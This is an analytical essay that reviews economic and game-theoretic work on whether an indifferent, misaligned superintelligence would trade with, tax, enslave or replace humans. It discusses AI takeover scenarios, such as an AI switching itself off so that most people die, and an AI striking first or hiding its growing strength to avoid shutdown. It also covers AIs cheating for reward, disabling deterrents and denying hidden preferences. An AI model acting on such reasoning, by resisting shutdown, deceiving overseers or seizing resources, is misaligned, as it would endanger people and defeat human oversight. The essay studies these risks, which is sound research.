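Economists have recently debated whether people could earn a living in an economy full of very capable AI. Most assume that machines have owners and obey the law, so they study wages rather than extermination. But the wage they calculate is closely related to *V*. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin connect this work to the comparison with ants and ask whether a "God Machine" would have an opportunity cost, that is, whether it would have to give up one use of its resources to pursue another.

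Humans would still be worth trading with in the model Restrepo presents in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. People still earn something, because a computer that does one job can't do another at the same time. Their wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace them, or below it in jobs that aren't worth automating.

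Restrepo explains why machines wouldn't leave any essential work entirely to people, though comparative advantage might seem to imply that they would. If only people produced energy, for example, their output would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and the shortage would eventually limit the whole economy's growth unless machines produced energy too. People might keep work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts and hospitality.

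Restrepo also mentions the textbook result that when a large country trades with a small one, the large country makes both goods and its own costs set the price. If Freedonia were enormous, hot dogs would sell for 2.25 buns. Sylvania would get the whole benefit of the trade, and Freedonia would lose nothing if the trade ended. Similarly, in the version of the model where machines do every kind of work, a worker adds exactly as much as they earn, so nobody else loses if the worker stops and, in Restrepo's words, "we would not be missed". A single AI that set its own prices could gain more from human workers, but only by paying them less.

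Despite this, Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The argument depends on people and computing power being the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them, and wages may fall. Restrepo answers that people also own the land, so their wages and rents together would still rise. Owning the land would not protect them if an AI took it without paying.

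Responding to Restrepo's paper in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gains to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's workers would start from a partly automated economy. Wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain so much political power that workers no longer received what their work was worth.

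The best-known case for optimism is economist Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published in 2024 and reposted with clarifications in 2026. Smith imagines a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires him anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. Likewise, an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on work that people could do. In the repost, Smith stresses that this holds only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or a restriction on data centres. He thinks the real danger is that AI will use up the land and energy that people need, and he wants laws to prevent it.

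In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an exchange from 2024, Steve Newman asked why owners who wanted as much AI as possible wouldn't put everything into chip factories. The resources used to employ a human could instead help build another factory. Smith's proposed laws are a reasonable answer for an economy that people govern, but they wouldn't bind a superintelligence strong enough to ignore them.

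Building more AI does favour workers in one way. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, points out that every new AI agent needs computing power and so bids up its price. As AI improves, wages fall relative to the price of computing power, until people are again the cheaper choice for some tasks. He also expects cheap labour to encourage people to invent new kinds of work. But this keeps people employed by making their labour cheaper, which Hendrickson accepts would be little comfort if wages fell so far that people could barely survive on them.

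Whether humans are worth trading with also depends on how much there is for AI to do. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, argues that AI would replace people, as machines replaced horses, only if it can work without them, there is more computing power than the available tasks can use, and new tasks are too expensive to define. Suppose an AI solves 80% of the problems it tackles, each solution is worth 1, and turning a messy need into a problem the AI can tackle costs 0.5. Firms then keep creating problems until computing power is scarce and worth 0.3 per problem (0.8 minus 0.5). People can then earn something by doing work that saves computing power. If preparing a problem cost 0.9, firms would stop creating them, computing power would become free, and anyone less capable than the AI would lose their job.

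Garicano cites radiology as evidence that capable software need not replace people. By 2017, AI models beat radiologists on some benchmarks, yet demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record levels, because liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved. This is good evidence about AI that needs human help, but a superintelligence wouldn't need it. Even in Garicano's favourable case, his economic model shows only that wages stay above zero, which may not be enough to live on.

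### How scarce computing power is

For now, computing power is scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, compared with more than three billion human workers. But agents can work around the clock, and the same memory could run billions of them using efficient open models.

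A May 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib argues that the scarcity will last. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but the essay says chips can become only about 140 times denser before their parts are one carbon atom wide. That figure understates how much denser chips can get, because it is a ratio of two lengths. Chips are flat, so parts 140 times smaller in each direction would fit about 20,000 times as densely.

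AI has become cheaper more because of better algorithms than because of smaller parts. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. They expect both to reach limits eventually. They also cite an analysis of computer vision which found that human labour would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The five benchmarks it used cover mathematics, science and games, so physical work may get cheaper more slowly.

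Matthew Barnett, then writing for Epoch AI, warned in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that the historical rise in wages might not continue. Later that year, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argued in *Life after work* (2025) that most people would probably be much better off even if their wages collapsed, because they also have other income, such as investment returns. Their optimism therefore holds even if *V* collapses, but it depends on people's property instead of their work.

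Some work might keep its value because a human does it. Concertgoers, for example, pay partly for the human performers. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell shows that even a mild taste for work done by humans could in principle send most income to workers, if machine-made goods became so plentiful that people hardly wanted more of them. He doubts this will happen in practice, because he expects many other goods to stay scarce and some goods to stay valuable even when they are plentiful.

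An indifferent AI would have no preference for human involvement in itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, asks why a machine economy would involve humans in its factories and research if nobody cared whether they took part. A human audience might pay for a human ballerina, but an indifferent AI would pay only if the performance served its own goal. A market for human company would therefore need human customers who still had something to spend.

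### Humans as servants

Stock thinks people are already proving their worth. They build server farms and power stations for AI, expand chip production and mine rare earth minerals, and many of the brightest neglect their families to do it. He imagines a middling AI deciding to let humans carry on while they believe the machines serve them. He expects AI to keep humans because they are obedient and "pretty cheap too".

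Humans are worth trading with now because no machine can do all of their work. Whether that lasts depends on what else could do the work, and people are already developing machines that might. Stock describes how the need for humans might end, in a scenario he doesn't expect to happen. Over a century, people and AI together mass-produce intelligent robots and train them to do everything that humans do. One day the AI switches itself off. Without power, water or transport, 95% of people die within months. The AI then restarts, hunts down the survivors and takes over the infrastructure, which is almost undamaged.

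In the scenario, the AI uses the century to make people so dependent on technology that it can kill most of them just by switching itself off. An indifferent AI would also have a simpler reason to leave people alone as long as it needed them to supply its chips and electricity. That reason would weaken as people built and trained more robots for it.

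## Whether agreements could hold while humans still have power

Before any AI can defeat humanity without serious losses, there may be a period when a war would badly hurt both sides. *C*, what the AI gives up by removing people, would then be large even if the AI had no use for their work, because it would have to fight them. People could offer to share the world's resources in return for peace, and an indifferent AI might accept. But the agreement might not last, because the AI would probably be getting stronger the whole time.

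### Why enemies usually settle

Political scientists developed a theory of such situations to explain wars between countries. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argued that there is nearly always a settlement that two rational enemies would both prefer to fighting. War destroys things, so the two sides could agree in advance on roughly the division they expect a war to produce and share what the fighting would have destroyed. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) reports that scholars now understand war as a failure of bargaining.

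Suppose an AI and humanity both want a stake worth 100, such as the world's electricity. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war does 20 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each of them. Any split that gives the AI between 30 and 70 leaves both sides better off than a war would. The range is 40 wide because the war would do 40 worth of damage in total.

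This fits the earlier claim that rivals with different goals usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and catch rodents, which are easier to find near the herd. People avoid jellyfish by swimming somewhere else, which they find easier than trying to exterminate them.

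Some optimists expect the same pattern to hold for a misaligned AI, however capable it becomes. They argue that greater ability would make it easier for the AI both to destroy people and to avoid them, so the odds of a catastrophe should stay about the same. That doesn't follow, because an AI that avoids people leaves them with whatever it wanted from them, while one that can remove them with almost no effort or risk gets to keep it. The monkeys and the wolves also had a very long time to get used to each other, and neither species suddenly became much stronger.

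Fearon's theory leaves two main reasons why rational enemies might fight anyway. They may disagree about who would win, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

### When each side expects to win

Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, while humans put their own chance at 70%. The AI will demand at least 60 and humans at least 50, but there is only 100 to divide. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 140%.

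In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of military victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. There has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and even an AI's developers have limited insight into how it would pursue its goals. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence differently, and both would have reasons to bluff.

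Goldstein worries that many people will assume an AI can only be a docile servant. Leaders who thought this would put their own chance of winning at 100% and insist on keeping at least 80. They then couldn't make a deal with any AI that put its own chance above 40%. Better tests of what AI systems can do and realistic war games would reduce this danger.

### Why a growing power cannot bind itself

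*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that two sides can go to war even when they agree about their chances of winning. Suppose the stakes are worth 100, each side loses 20 by fighting, and both know that the AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 50% to 95%. The AI could then expect 95 − 20 = 75 from fighting, so it would accept no less in a deal. Humans would get at most 25, and might get nothing, because even nothing would be better for them than a war worth −15. Fighting now is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to them, so they may prefer to attack early, even though a lasting even split would give each side 50.

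The AI would gain by promising never to take more than 50, and it might intend to keep the promise. But once it was stronger, it would get 25 less by keeping the promise than by breaking it. A *credible commitment* is a promise that the other side has reason to believe will be kept even when breaking it would be advantageous. A party that is growing stronger cannot make one unless something will make it keep the promise once it is stronger.

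In this example, humans prefer an early war if the rise in the AI's chance of winning, multiplied by the stake, is greater than the total damage war would do to both sides. A rise of 45 percentage points is worth 45, which is more than the damage of 40. If the AI's chance were going to rise only to 85%, humans could hope for as much as 35 by waiting, which is more than an early attack would be worth.

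So far, the two sides divide the stake only once. If they divided 100 every year, the AI could compensate humans in advance for its future strength by giving them more now. That works if the future is short, but it can fail over a longer one. Suppose they have four years of income to divide, the AI's chance of winning a war jumps to 95% after the first year, and the winner takes everything from then on. Fighting at once is worth 180 to humans, which is half of 400, less the 20 they lose in a war. From the second year onwards, the AI could get 265 by fighting, which leaves at most 35 of the remaining 300 for humans. Even if the AI gave them all of the first year's income, they would end up with only 135, less than they could expect from fighting at once, and they couldn't rely on a promise of more later.

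Goldstein points to later work by Fearon suggesting that gradual changes in power are less dangerous than sudden ones, since the sides can keep renegotiating. If the AI's chance of winning a war rose by five percentage points at a time, no single increase would be worth fighting over. But people could keep the peace this way and still gradually concede nearly everything.

AI seems unusually likely to produce sudden changes. Goldstein notes that AI systems tend to get better at most tasks with more data and computing power, and that some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew. AI systems that help improve AI could speed this up further. Countries have gone to war over much slower changes. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. An AI that expected people to shut it down to stop it from becoming too powerful might strike first,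 or hide how strong it was becoming.

The same logic could lead to conflict between countries. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state might attack a rival about to build a superintelligence, mainly because the rival couldn't credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later.

Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that let people install a reliable off switch would be much weaker in every later dispute, and people would be the weaker side if they let the AI improve itself. Goldstein compares these disputes to one over the Golan Heights, high ground that gives whoever holds it a military advantage. Nobody can install half an off switch, but the two sides could toss a coin to decide whether to install one, which would still be better than fighting. Powell argues that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem, and in this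 case the loser of the toss would have no reason to accept the result.

### Keeping a war limited

If a war did start, both sides might gain by limiting it. Human enemies often manage this without a formal agreement, by not crossing an obvious line such as a river, a national border or the use of nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines *focal points*. They work best when both sides have something similar to lose, as when a country spares its enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own.

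Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs would have many focal points. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could agree to spare in return, and its data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests creating similarities, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. He also suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and giving AIs a role in democratic government. The cap deals most directly with the commitment problem, because it limits the change in power that makes people want to attack early. A territory would give the AIs something to lose, but also a base that is hard for people to inspect.

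Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He writes that it doesn't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the losses from conflict shrink as one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger.

### Giving AIs the right to trade

Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, think the law could make peace more likely. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, and nobody has to settle whether a company is conscious before it gets them. The proposal is meant to protect people, whether or not AIs have feelings.

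They start from the present legal position, in which an AI is its developer's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the company. The company gets most of the benefit of replacing the AI, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a game that the two sides play once. "Attack" covers anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting the AI down. The AI's payoff comes first:

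| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans don't attack, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does best by acting against the other even though both would do better by cooperating.

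Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it. A simple promise of peace wouldn't help either, because if the AI broke a contract not to wipe out humanity, no court would remain to enforce it.

People could instead give AIs a right not to be deleted or have their goals changed, while still making them work. Salib and Goldstein suppose an AI that obeys under these conditions gets a payoff of 1,500 and its owners get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to going to war, which would give it 1,000, and the owners prefer using it to leaving it alone.

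But the arrangement is fragile. Owners have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, and they have to keep more than 3,000 or they would do better by leaving it alone. They can do both when attacking an unresisting opponent is worth 5,000, but no payment would work if it were worth only 3,999. Every gain for the AI also comes at its owners' expense, so the AI has reason to expect them to take it back.

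Trade is different because both sides gain from it. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Ordinary courts can enforce a bargain of that size. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side and that the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful surprise attack.

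They support this with evidence that trade makes conflict between people less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they all involve people trading with other people, and even then trade doesn't always keep the peace, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

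### How much trade peace would require

Salib and Goldstein leave out the fact that later gains may be worth less than earlier ones. They write that including it would in general only mean that more trades were required. This is a mistake, because with enough discounting no number of trades is sufficient. A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a gain one period later is worth now. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a total value of

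3 ÷ (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.99, the total is 300, even if the trading never stops. It exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would need to value a gain a year from now at about 80% of the same gain today. With one trade a year, it would need to value that gain at more than 99.94% of the same gain today. A risk that trading will end has the same effect as impatience. If each trade had a 1% chance of being the last, even a perfectly patient AI would expect a total of only 300.

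Bigger trades would solve this problem. If each were worth 60 instead of 3, the total at a discount factor of 0.99 would be 6,000. The numbers are only illustrations, as Salib and Goldstein say, and a real economy might include billions of contracts. So their argument depends on how much trade would be worth compared with what an attacker could seize.

Each side also has to trust the other. If the AI is about to attack, people do better by attacking too, and the same is true the other way round. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and call the new game a *stag hunt*, in which both mutual attack and mutual cooperation are stable. Suppose that each side must choose now between attacking and trading, and that a side which tries to trade with an attacker gets nothing. The payoffs then determine how much trust is necessary:

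| Value of lasting trade to each side | How sure each must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Peace first becomes more valuable than a surprise attack at 1,667 trades, but even then a one-in-500 suspicion of attack would be enough to start a war. Trade reliably keeps the peace only if it is worth much more than it is at that point. Salib and Goldstein expect the value of lasting trade to become enormous, in which case peace would require only modest trust.

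They suggest building that trust early, by granting rights while AIs are still too weak to threaten anyone. People could exploit such AIs, so giving up some of the profit would be evidence that people meant to cooperate. But this wouldn't show people what the AIs intend, because a weak AI that planned to attack later would keep its contracts just as carefully as one that planned to go on trading.

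### What happens when the AI outgrows the deal

An AI that can own property can also buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein take this objection seriously, but reply that an AI strong enough to threaten people but too weak to be sure of winning would attack anyway if it had no rights. On their account, rights could make matters worse only by delaying a war that people might have won, giving the AI time to become too strong to beat.

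This reply relies on the claim that war is almost certain without rights, and that claim depends on the payoffs they chose. They mention that the relationship might already be a stag hunt. If so, peace would be possible without new rights, and there would be less reason to accept the risk of letting AIs grow rich.

To limit that risk, they would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and require them to record how they use computing power. They would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. An AI with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it. But regulators would have to catch violations, and the AI might be better at hiding them than regulators are at finding them.

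They also suggest making war more damaging to the AI. People could build an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. This would hurt the AI much more than people, who can live without such chips. In the earlier example, suppose the system raised the AI's losses from war from 20 to 60. Even with a 95% chance of winning, the AI would then get only 35 on average by fighting. People could hope to keep as much as 65, so they would no longer have a reason to attack early. However, the system would have to survive the AI's attempts to disable it, and an accident could set it off.

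Salib and Goldstein accept that none of this would restrain an AI that could win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from people's work. They think AIs would have to become extremely powerful before that happened. Their hope for lasting peace depends on human work staying valuable, and they agree that an AI short of energy would rather let people starve than share its power supply. The same problem arises whenever the resources needed to keep a person alive are worth more than that person's work.

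People might instead use their power while they still have it to make a deal, helping an AI now in return for a promised tiny share of what it later controls. The AI could give up that share as easily as Bernard Arnault could give away $77. But once it no longer needed help, it would keep its promise only if it wanted to or had built itself so that it couldn't break it.

People would need to know which kind of AI they were dealing with before they helped it. Soares has argued that people can't count on such deals unless they understand the AI well enough to tell a real commitment from a lie. A common reply is that people who could read an AI's intentions that well could probably build a safe one instead. But checking whether an AI will honour one particular promise could be easier than giving it good values in general, though nobody can do either reliably at present.

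### Giving AIs what they want when it is cheap

Bargaining is easier if the AI doesn't want much. A 2026 proposal recommends that developers find out which unintended preferences an AI has and satisfy those that are easy to satisfy, so long as they don't catch it undermining their control. For example, training might produce an AI that wants a high score on each task. Developers could give it nearly the full score every time, with a small bonus for good work. If they make it compete for the score instead, it has a reason to cheat, and punishing the cheating they notice may teach it to cheat more carefully.

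Suppose that cooperation gives the AI 99% of what it wants, and that it is 98% sure the developers will honor the agreement. Cooperation is then worth about 0.97 to the AI, where 1 means getting everything it wants. If a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing, rebelling makes sense only if its chance of success is above 97%. An AI with a 95% chance of winning would cooperate, whereas the AI in the earlier example, which wanted as much of the stake as it could get, would demand at least 75.

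An AI's wants that are easy to satisfy can be compared to hunger, which may lead people to steal but doesn't stop them from being decent when they have enough to eat. An AI whose wants were satisfied might also do better work on tasks that people can't easily check, because it would have less reason to fake the results. It might instead become lazy, but developers could test for that.

A more serious problem is that an AI may want several things at once. If nine-tenths of its motivation is to score well and one-tenth is to gain power, then once the first is satisfied, the second could drive nearly everything it does. The AI might be more cautious because it could still lose its rewards, but it could also spend its effort planning a rebellion instead of pursuing high scores.

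Developers would also have to discover what the AI wanted. An informal test for the proposal let Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 choose between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model chose the donation in one run and declined to choose in the other, and both times it denied having hidden preferences of this kind. Two runs are very little evidence, and an AI that thought its developers would disapprove of its wants might deny them too. The AI must also believe that the developers will keep their promises, which is difficult when they control much of what it learns about the world.

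The author admits that this approach would not keep people safe from AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. An AI that is 99.9% sure it can take control no longer has to care whether its developers are 98% or 99% likely to keep giving it high scores, because it can secure those scores permanently by taking over the computer that awards them.

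## Whether an AI far stronger than humans would restrain itself

An AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses would have little reason to fear a war, and no one could punish it for breaking an agreement. What it gives up by removing people, *C*, would then depend almost entirely on what they would have gone on producing. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues that the prospect of losing that production could be enough to stop it from destroying people, or even from taking everything they have.

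Thompson posted the paper in November 2025 and revised it in June 2026. He imagines an AI that gives human welfare zero weight, so the argument doesn't rely on kindness. The AI's goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and stealing is cheaper. In four cases, Thompson takes away people's means of protecting themselves and asks what the AI would do.

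### Punishment and flight

In the first case, people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting off its electricity, but they will do so only if that costs them less than tolerating the theft. Suppose a theft would cost people 50. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost them 20, they would do it, and the AI, expecting this, would buy the zinc. If it would cost them 80, they would let the theft go, so the AI would steal. Thompson adds that people might sensibly tolerate some theft by AIs, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would be too expensive.

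In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other areas. If it takes everything, people will move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The AI may therefore *skim*, taking little enough that people prefer to stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

This works only if some rival wants the refugees. Thompson assumes the rival would take less from them, perhaps because it doesn't need much zinc. But an indifferent AI would take them in only if their work was worth more to it than their upkeep. Horses had millions of possible owners when the car arrived, but this didn't save their jobs. The AIs might also agree not to compete for people, which Thompson mentions as one way to reach his third case.

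### One AI that rules and taxes

In the third case, a single AI rules and people have nowhere to go. Thompson applies an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an interest in its prosperity, because there is more to tax. The AI can take part of what people produce every year and give them nothing for it, while leaving them enough to make it worth producing more. Or it can take everything now, which brings in more this year but less in every later year, because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce and less to produce it with.

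Let *S* be the gain from taking everything once, *T* the yearly tax, and *s* the smaller amount the AI could take each year after the theft. If δ is the AI's yearly discount factor, taxing people for ever is worth

*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T* ÷ (1 − δ)

and taking everything at once is worth

*S* + δ*s* ÷ (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S*(1 − δ) + δ*s*, which rearranges to

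δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) ÷ (*S* − *s*)

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5. The threshold is 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.8 values taxing at 150 and theft at 120, so it taxes. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 values them at 60 and 105, so it takes everything. (The same condition decides whether the AI skims in the second case, where *T* is the amount it skims and *s* is what it can still take after people flee.)

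The threshold depends heavily on how much the theft reduces later production. If the AI could still take 25 a year afterwards, it would prefer taxing only if its discount factor were at least 0.93. If it could still take 30, it would lose nothing in later years by stealing first, so it would always steal. In this model, people are therefore safest if robbing them would ruin their economy.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it would have no natural lifespan and could keep backup copies of itself. He describes it as a "rational autocrat" that might even help people prosper. It could also limit its own powers, for example by fixing a tax schedule or capping its share, so that people would invest more. Human rulers have sometimes done this for the same reason.

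Some researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the near future, since these would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because in his model a powerful AI with no interest in the future takes everything.

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it. In Thompson's third case, a ruler that breaks its promises does face a punishment of a sort, because its people will produce less. But this would only deter an AI that still wanted what they produced.

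A long life doesn't guarantee patience either. Suppose the AI can double its resources every year by investing them. A unit it seizes today becomes two units next year, so it should value a unit of next year's tax at only half a unit now. That gives it an effective discount factor of 0.5, even if it expects to live for ever and doesn't mind waiting. In the example above, the AI would take everything if its resources grew by more than about 36% a year, unless the human economy and the tax grew quickly too. An AI might therefore be most dangerous while it is expanding rapidly, though it would become more patient as its growth slowed.

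### Payment in advance

In the fourth case, the AI has no interest in the future of the people it robs, because it can take from them only once. This might happen if many AIs are competing for the same zinc and none has a secure hold on it. Thompson adapts this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

If people produced a large surplus of zinc, the AI would take it, so they produce only what they need. That amount isn't worth the trouble of stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay people in advance and wait for them to produce it.

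Suppose buying the zinc is worth 50 to the AI, and ignoring people and doing something else is worth 40. If β is the discount factor for the time it has to wait, paying in advance is worth 50β. The AI pays if β is at least 0.8. Otherwise it ignores people, who stay poor but keep the little they have.

People do surprisingly well in Thompson's model of this case, which he presents as the bleakest. If the AI is patient enough to pay them, they get the full benefit of trade, whereas the AI in the third case taxed them and gave them nothing. This is partly because the AI in the model can't threaten them. An AI that could defeat humanity could presumably order people to produce zinc and kill those who refused.

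Refusing to work also protects only things that people haven't made yet, since, as Thompson puts it, the AI cannot steal what does not exist. But the land under a zinc mine, the rivers, the sunlight and the atoms in the miners' bodies already exist. In the parking lot analogy, the builders want the site, so the ants couldn't save it by refusing to work.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is impatient. He thinks the usual argument, that a powerful and misaligned AI means doom, leaves out at least one of these conditions.

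### Whether human output would stay worth having

The argument assumes that the AI wants something people produce and has no better way of getting it. Thompson defends this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at making zinc, its processing power might be more valuable for designing nanomachines or solving interstellar engineering problems, so it would leave the zinc to them.

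As in Ricardo's example, this shows that people would have something to offer, but not that their work would be worth the resources that sustain them. The AI could also design a zinc-mining robot once and let a much simpler program run it, which would leave the AI free to work on interstellar engineering.

Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. Such an AI would have little reason to steal, he writes, but it might still do great harm as a side effect, such as through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop. This follows the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the victims of pollution can pay the polluter to cut back if bargaining and enforcement cost little enough. Thompson argues that people would be willing to pay more to stop worse harm.

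People may be willing to bargain for an AI's restraint but have too little to offer, and an AI that needs nothing from them is the hardest kind to bribe. Suppose it was about to block the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and people offered it all the energy they now use in return for leaving the light alone. That would be about a ten-thousandth of the energy they were asking it to give up. They would also need someone to enforce the bargain after they had handed over the energy.

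In his conclusion, Thompson also considers the objection that an AI might enslave people. He treats this as a version of the third case, with a "rational slave-owner" in place of the autocrat. If healthy, educated people produced more, a patient AI would give them health care and education. If torture made them produce less, it would avoid torturing them out of self-interest. By the same reasoning, it would use any cruelty that brought it a net gain. It would also have no reason to feed people who were too old or ill to work, unless neglecting them made the others work less. Even if this arrangement kept most people alive, it would be hard to reconcile with human dignity.

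### When the AI can replace people

In Thompson's model, the AI can tax people or rob them, but it can't replace them. An extension of the model, not found in his paper, adds that option. Suppose the AI can pay a one-off cost *K* to remove people and put machines on the land they were using. The machines then yield *R* = 40 a year after running costs, compared with 30 from the tax.

Replacing people is worth *R* ÷ (1 − δ) − *K*, and taxing them is still worth *T* ÷ (1 − δ). Taxing is better only if

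*K* > (*R* − *T*) ÷ (1 − δ) = 10 ÷ (1 − δ)

| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of taking everything once | Value of replacing people, before paying *K* | *K* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 150 | 120 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

All three of these AIs would rather tax people than rob them. But a more patient AI will pay more to replace them, because it gives more weight to the extra 10 a year in the distant future. This differs from Thompson's model, where patience protects people. An AI with a discount factor of 0.8 would not replace them at a cost of 60, while one with a discount factor of 0.99 would replace them even at a cost of 900.

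The numbers are made up. If *R* were no higher than *T*, people would be safe, because replacing them would not be worthwhile however patient the AI was. This comparison resembles the earlier one between the value of people's work and their upkeep, because *R* measures what the AI could otherwise do with the resources that sustain them. The model also leaves out the AI's chance to seize what people own on the way to replacing them. If it could take 100 in the first year and start up the machines in the second, every figure in the last column would rise by 60.

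The cost of replacing people, *K*, would probably fall as technology improved. Suppose *K* starts at 200 and falls by 10% a year, and the AI has a discount factor of 0.9. Each year it waits, the AI loses 10 in output, but replacement gets cheaper. It should keep taxing people until waiting another year would save less than 10, which happens when *K* has fallen to about 53. So it would tax people for 13 years and then replace them. During those years, people could easily mistake its restraint for a lasting arrangement, much as they do in Stock's scenario about the robots.

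Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar turning point in a model where the AIs don't plan. They start from the writer Samuel Butler's 1863 conjecture that machines would probably treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. In the model, some copies of an AI spend part of their resources on helping people, while others spend everything on making more copies. Families of AIs that multiply faster gradually become more common.

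Helping people slows the growth of a family of AI copies in normal times. But the copies share software and computers, so a single failure can affect all of them at once. People then prefer to repair copies that have helped them. Helpfulness is therefore like insurance, and a family with some helpful copies can grow faster in the long run than one with none.

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a failure occurs in 5% of generations, a copy that helps people gives up a tenth of its normal growth, and people direct their repairs correctly 95% of the time. By Lo and Zhao's formula, natural selection favours a family in which about 45% of the copies help people. They then let the AIs use resources to repair themselves. In this example, a unit of resources used to help people brings nine units of repair after a failure. If a unit used for self-repair brings less than nine, selection still favours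 helping people, but as soon as it brings more, the share of helpful copies drops to zero.

Helpfulness can disappear even if the AIs never get better at repairing themselves. As they multiply, people have less time for each one, so every copy gets less in return for helping. If the AIs can keep multiplying without human repairs, selection eventually removes the helpful ones. AIs that can't repair themselves at all never drive people to extinction in this model, because they decline too when there are fewer people to repair them.

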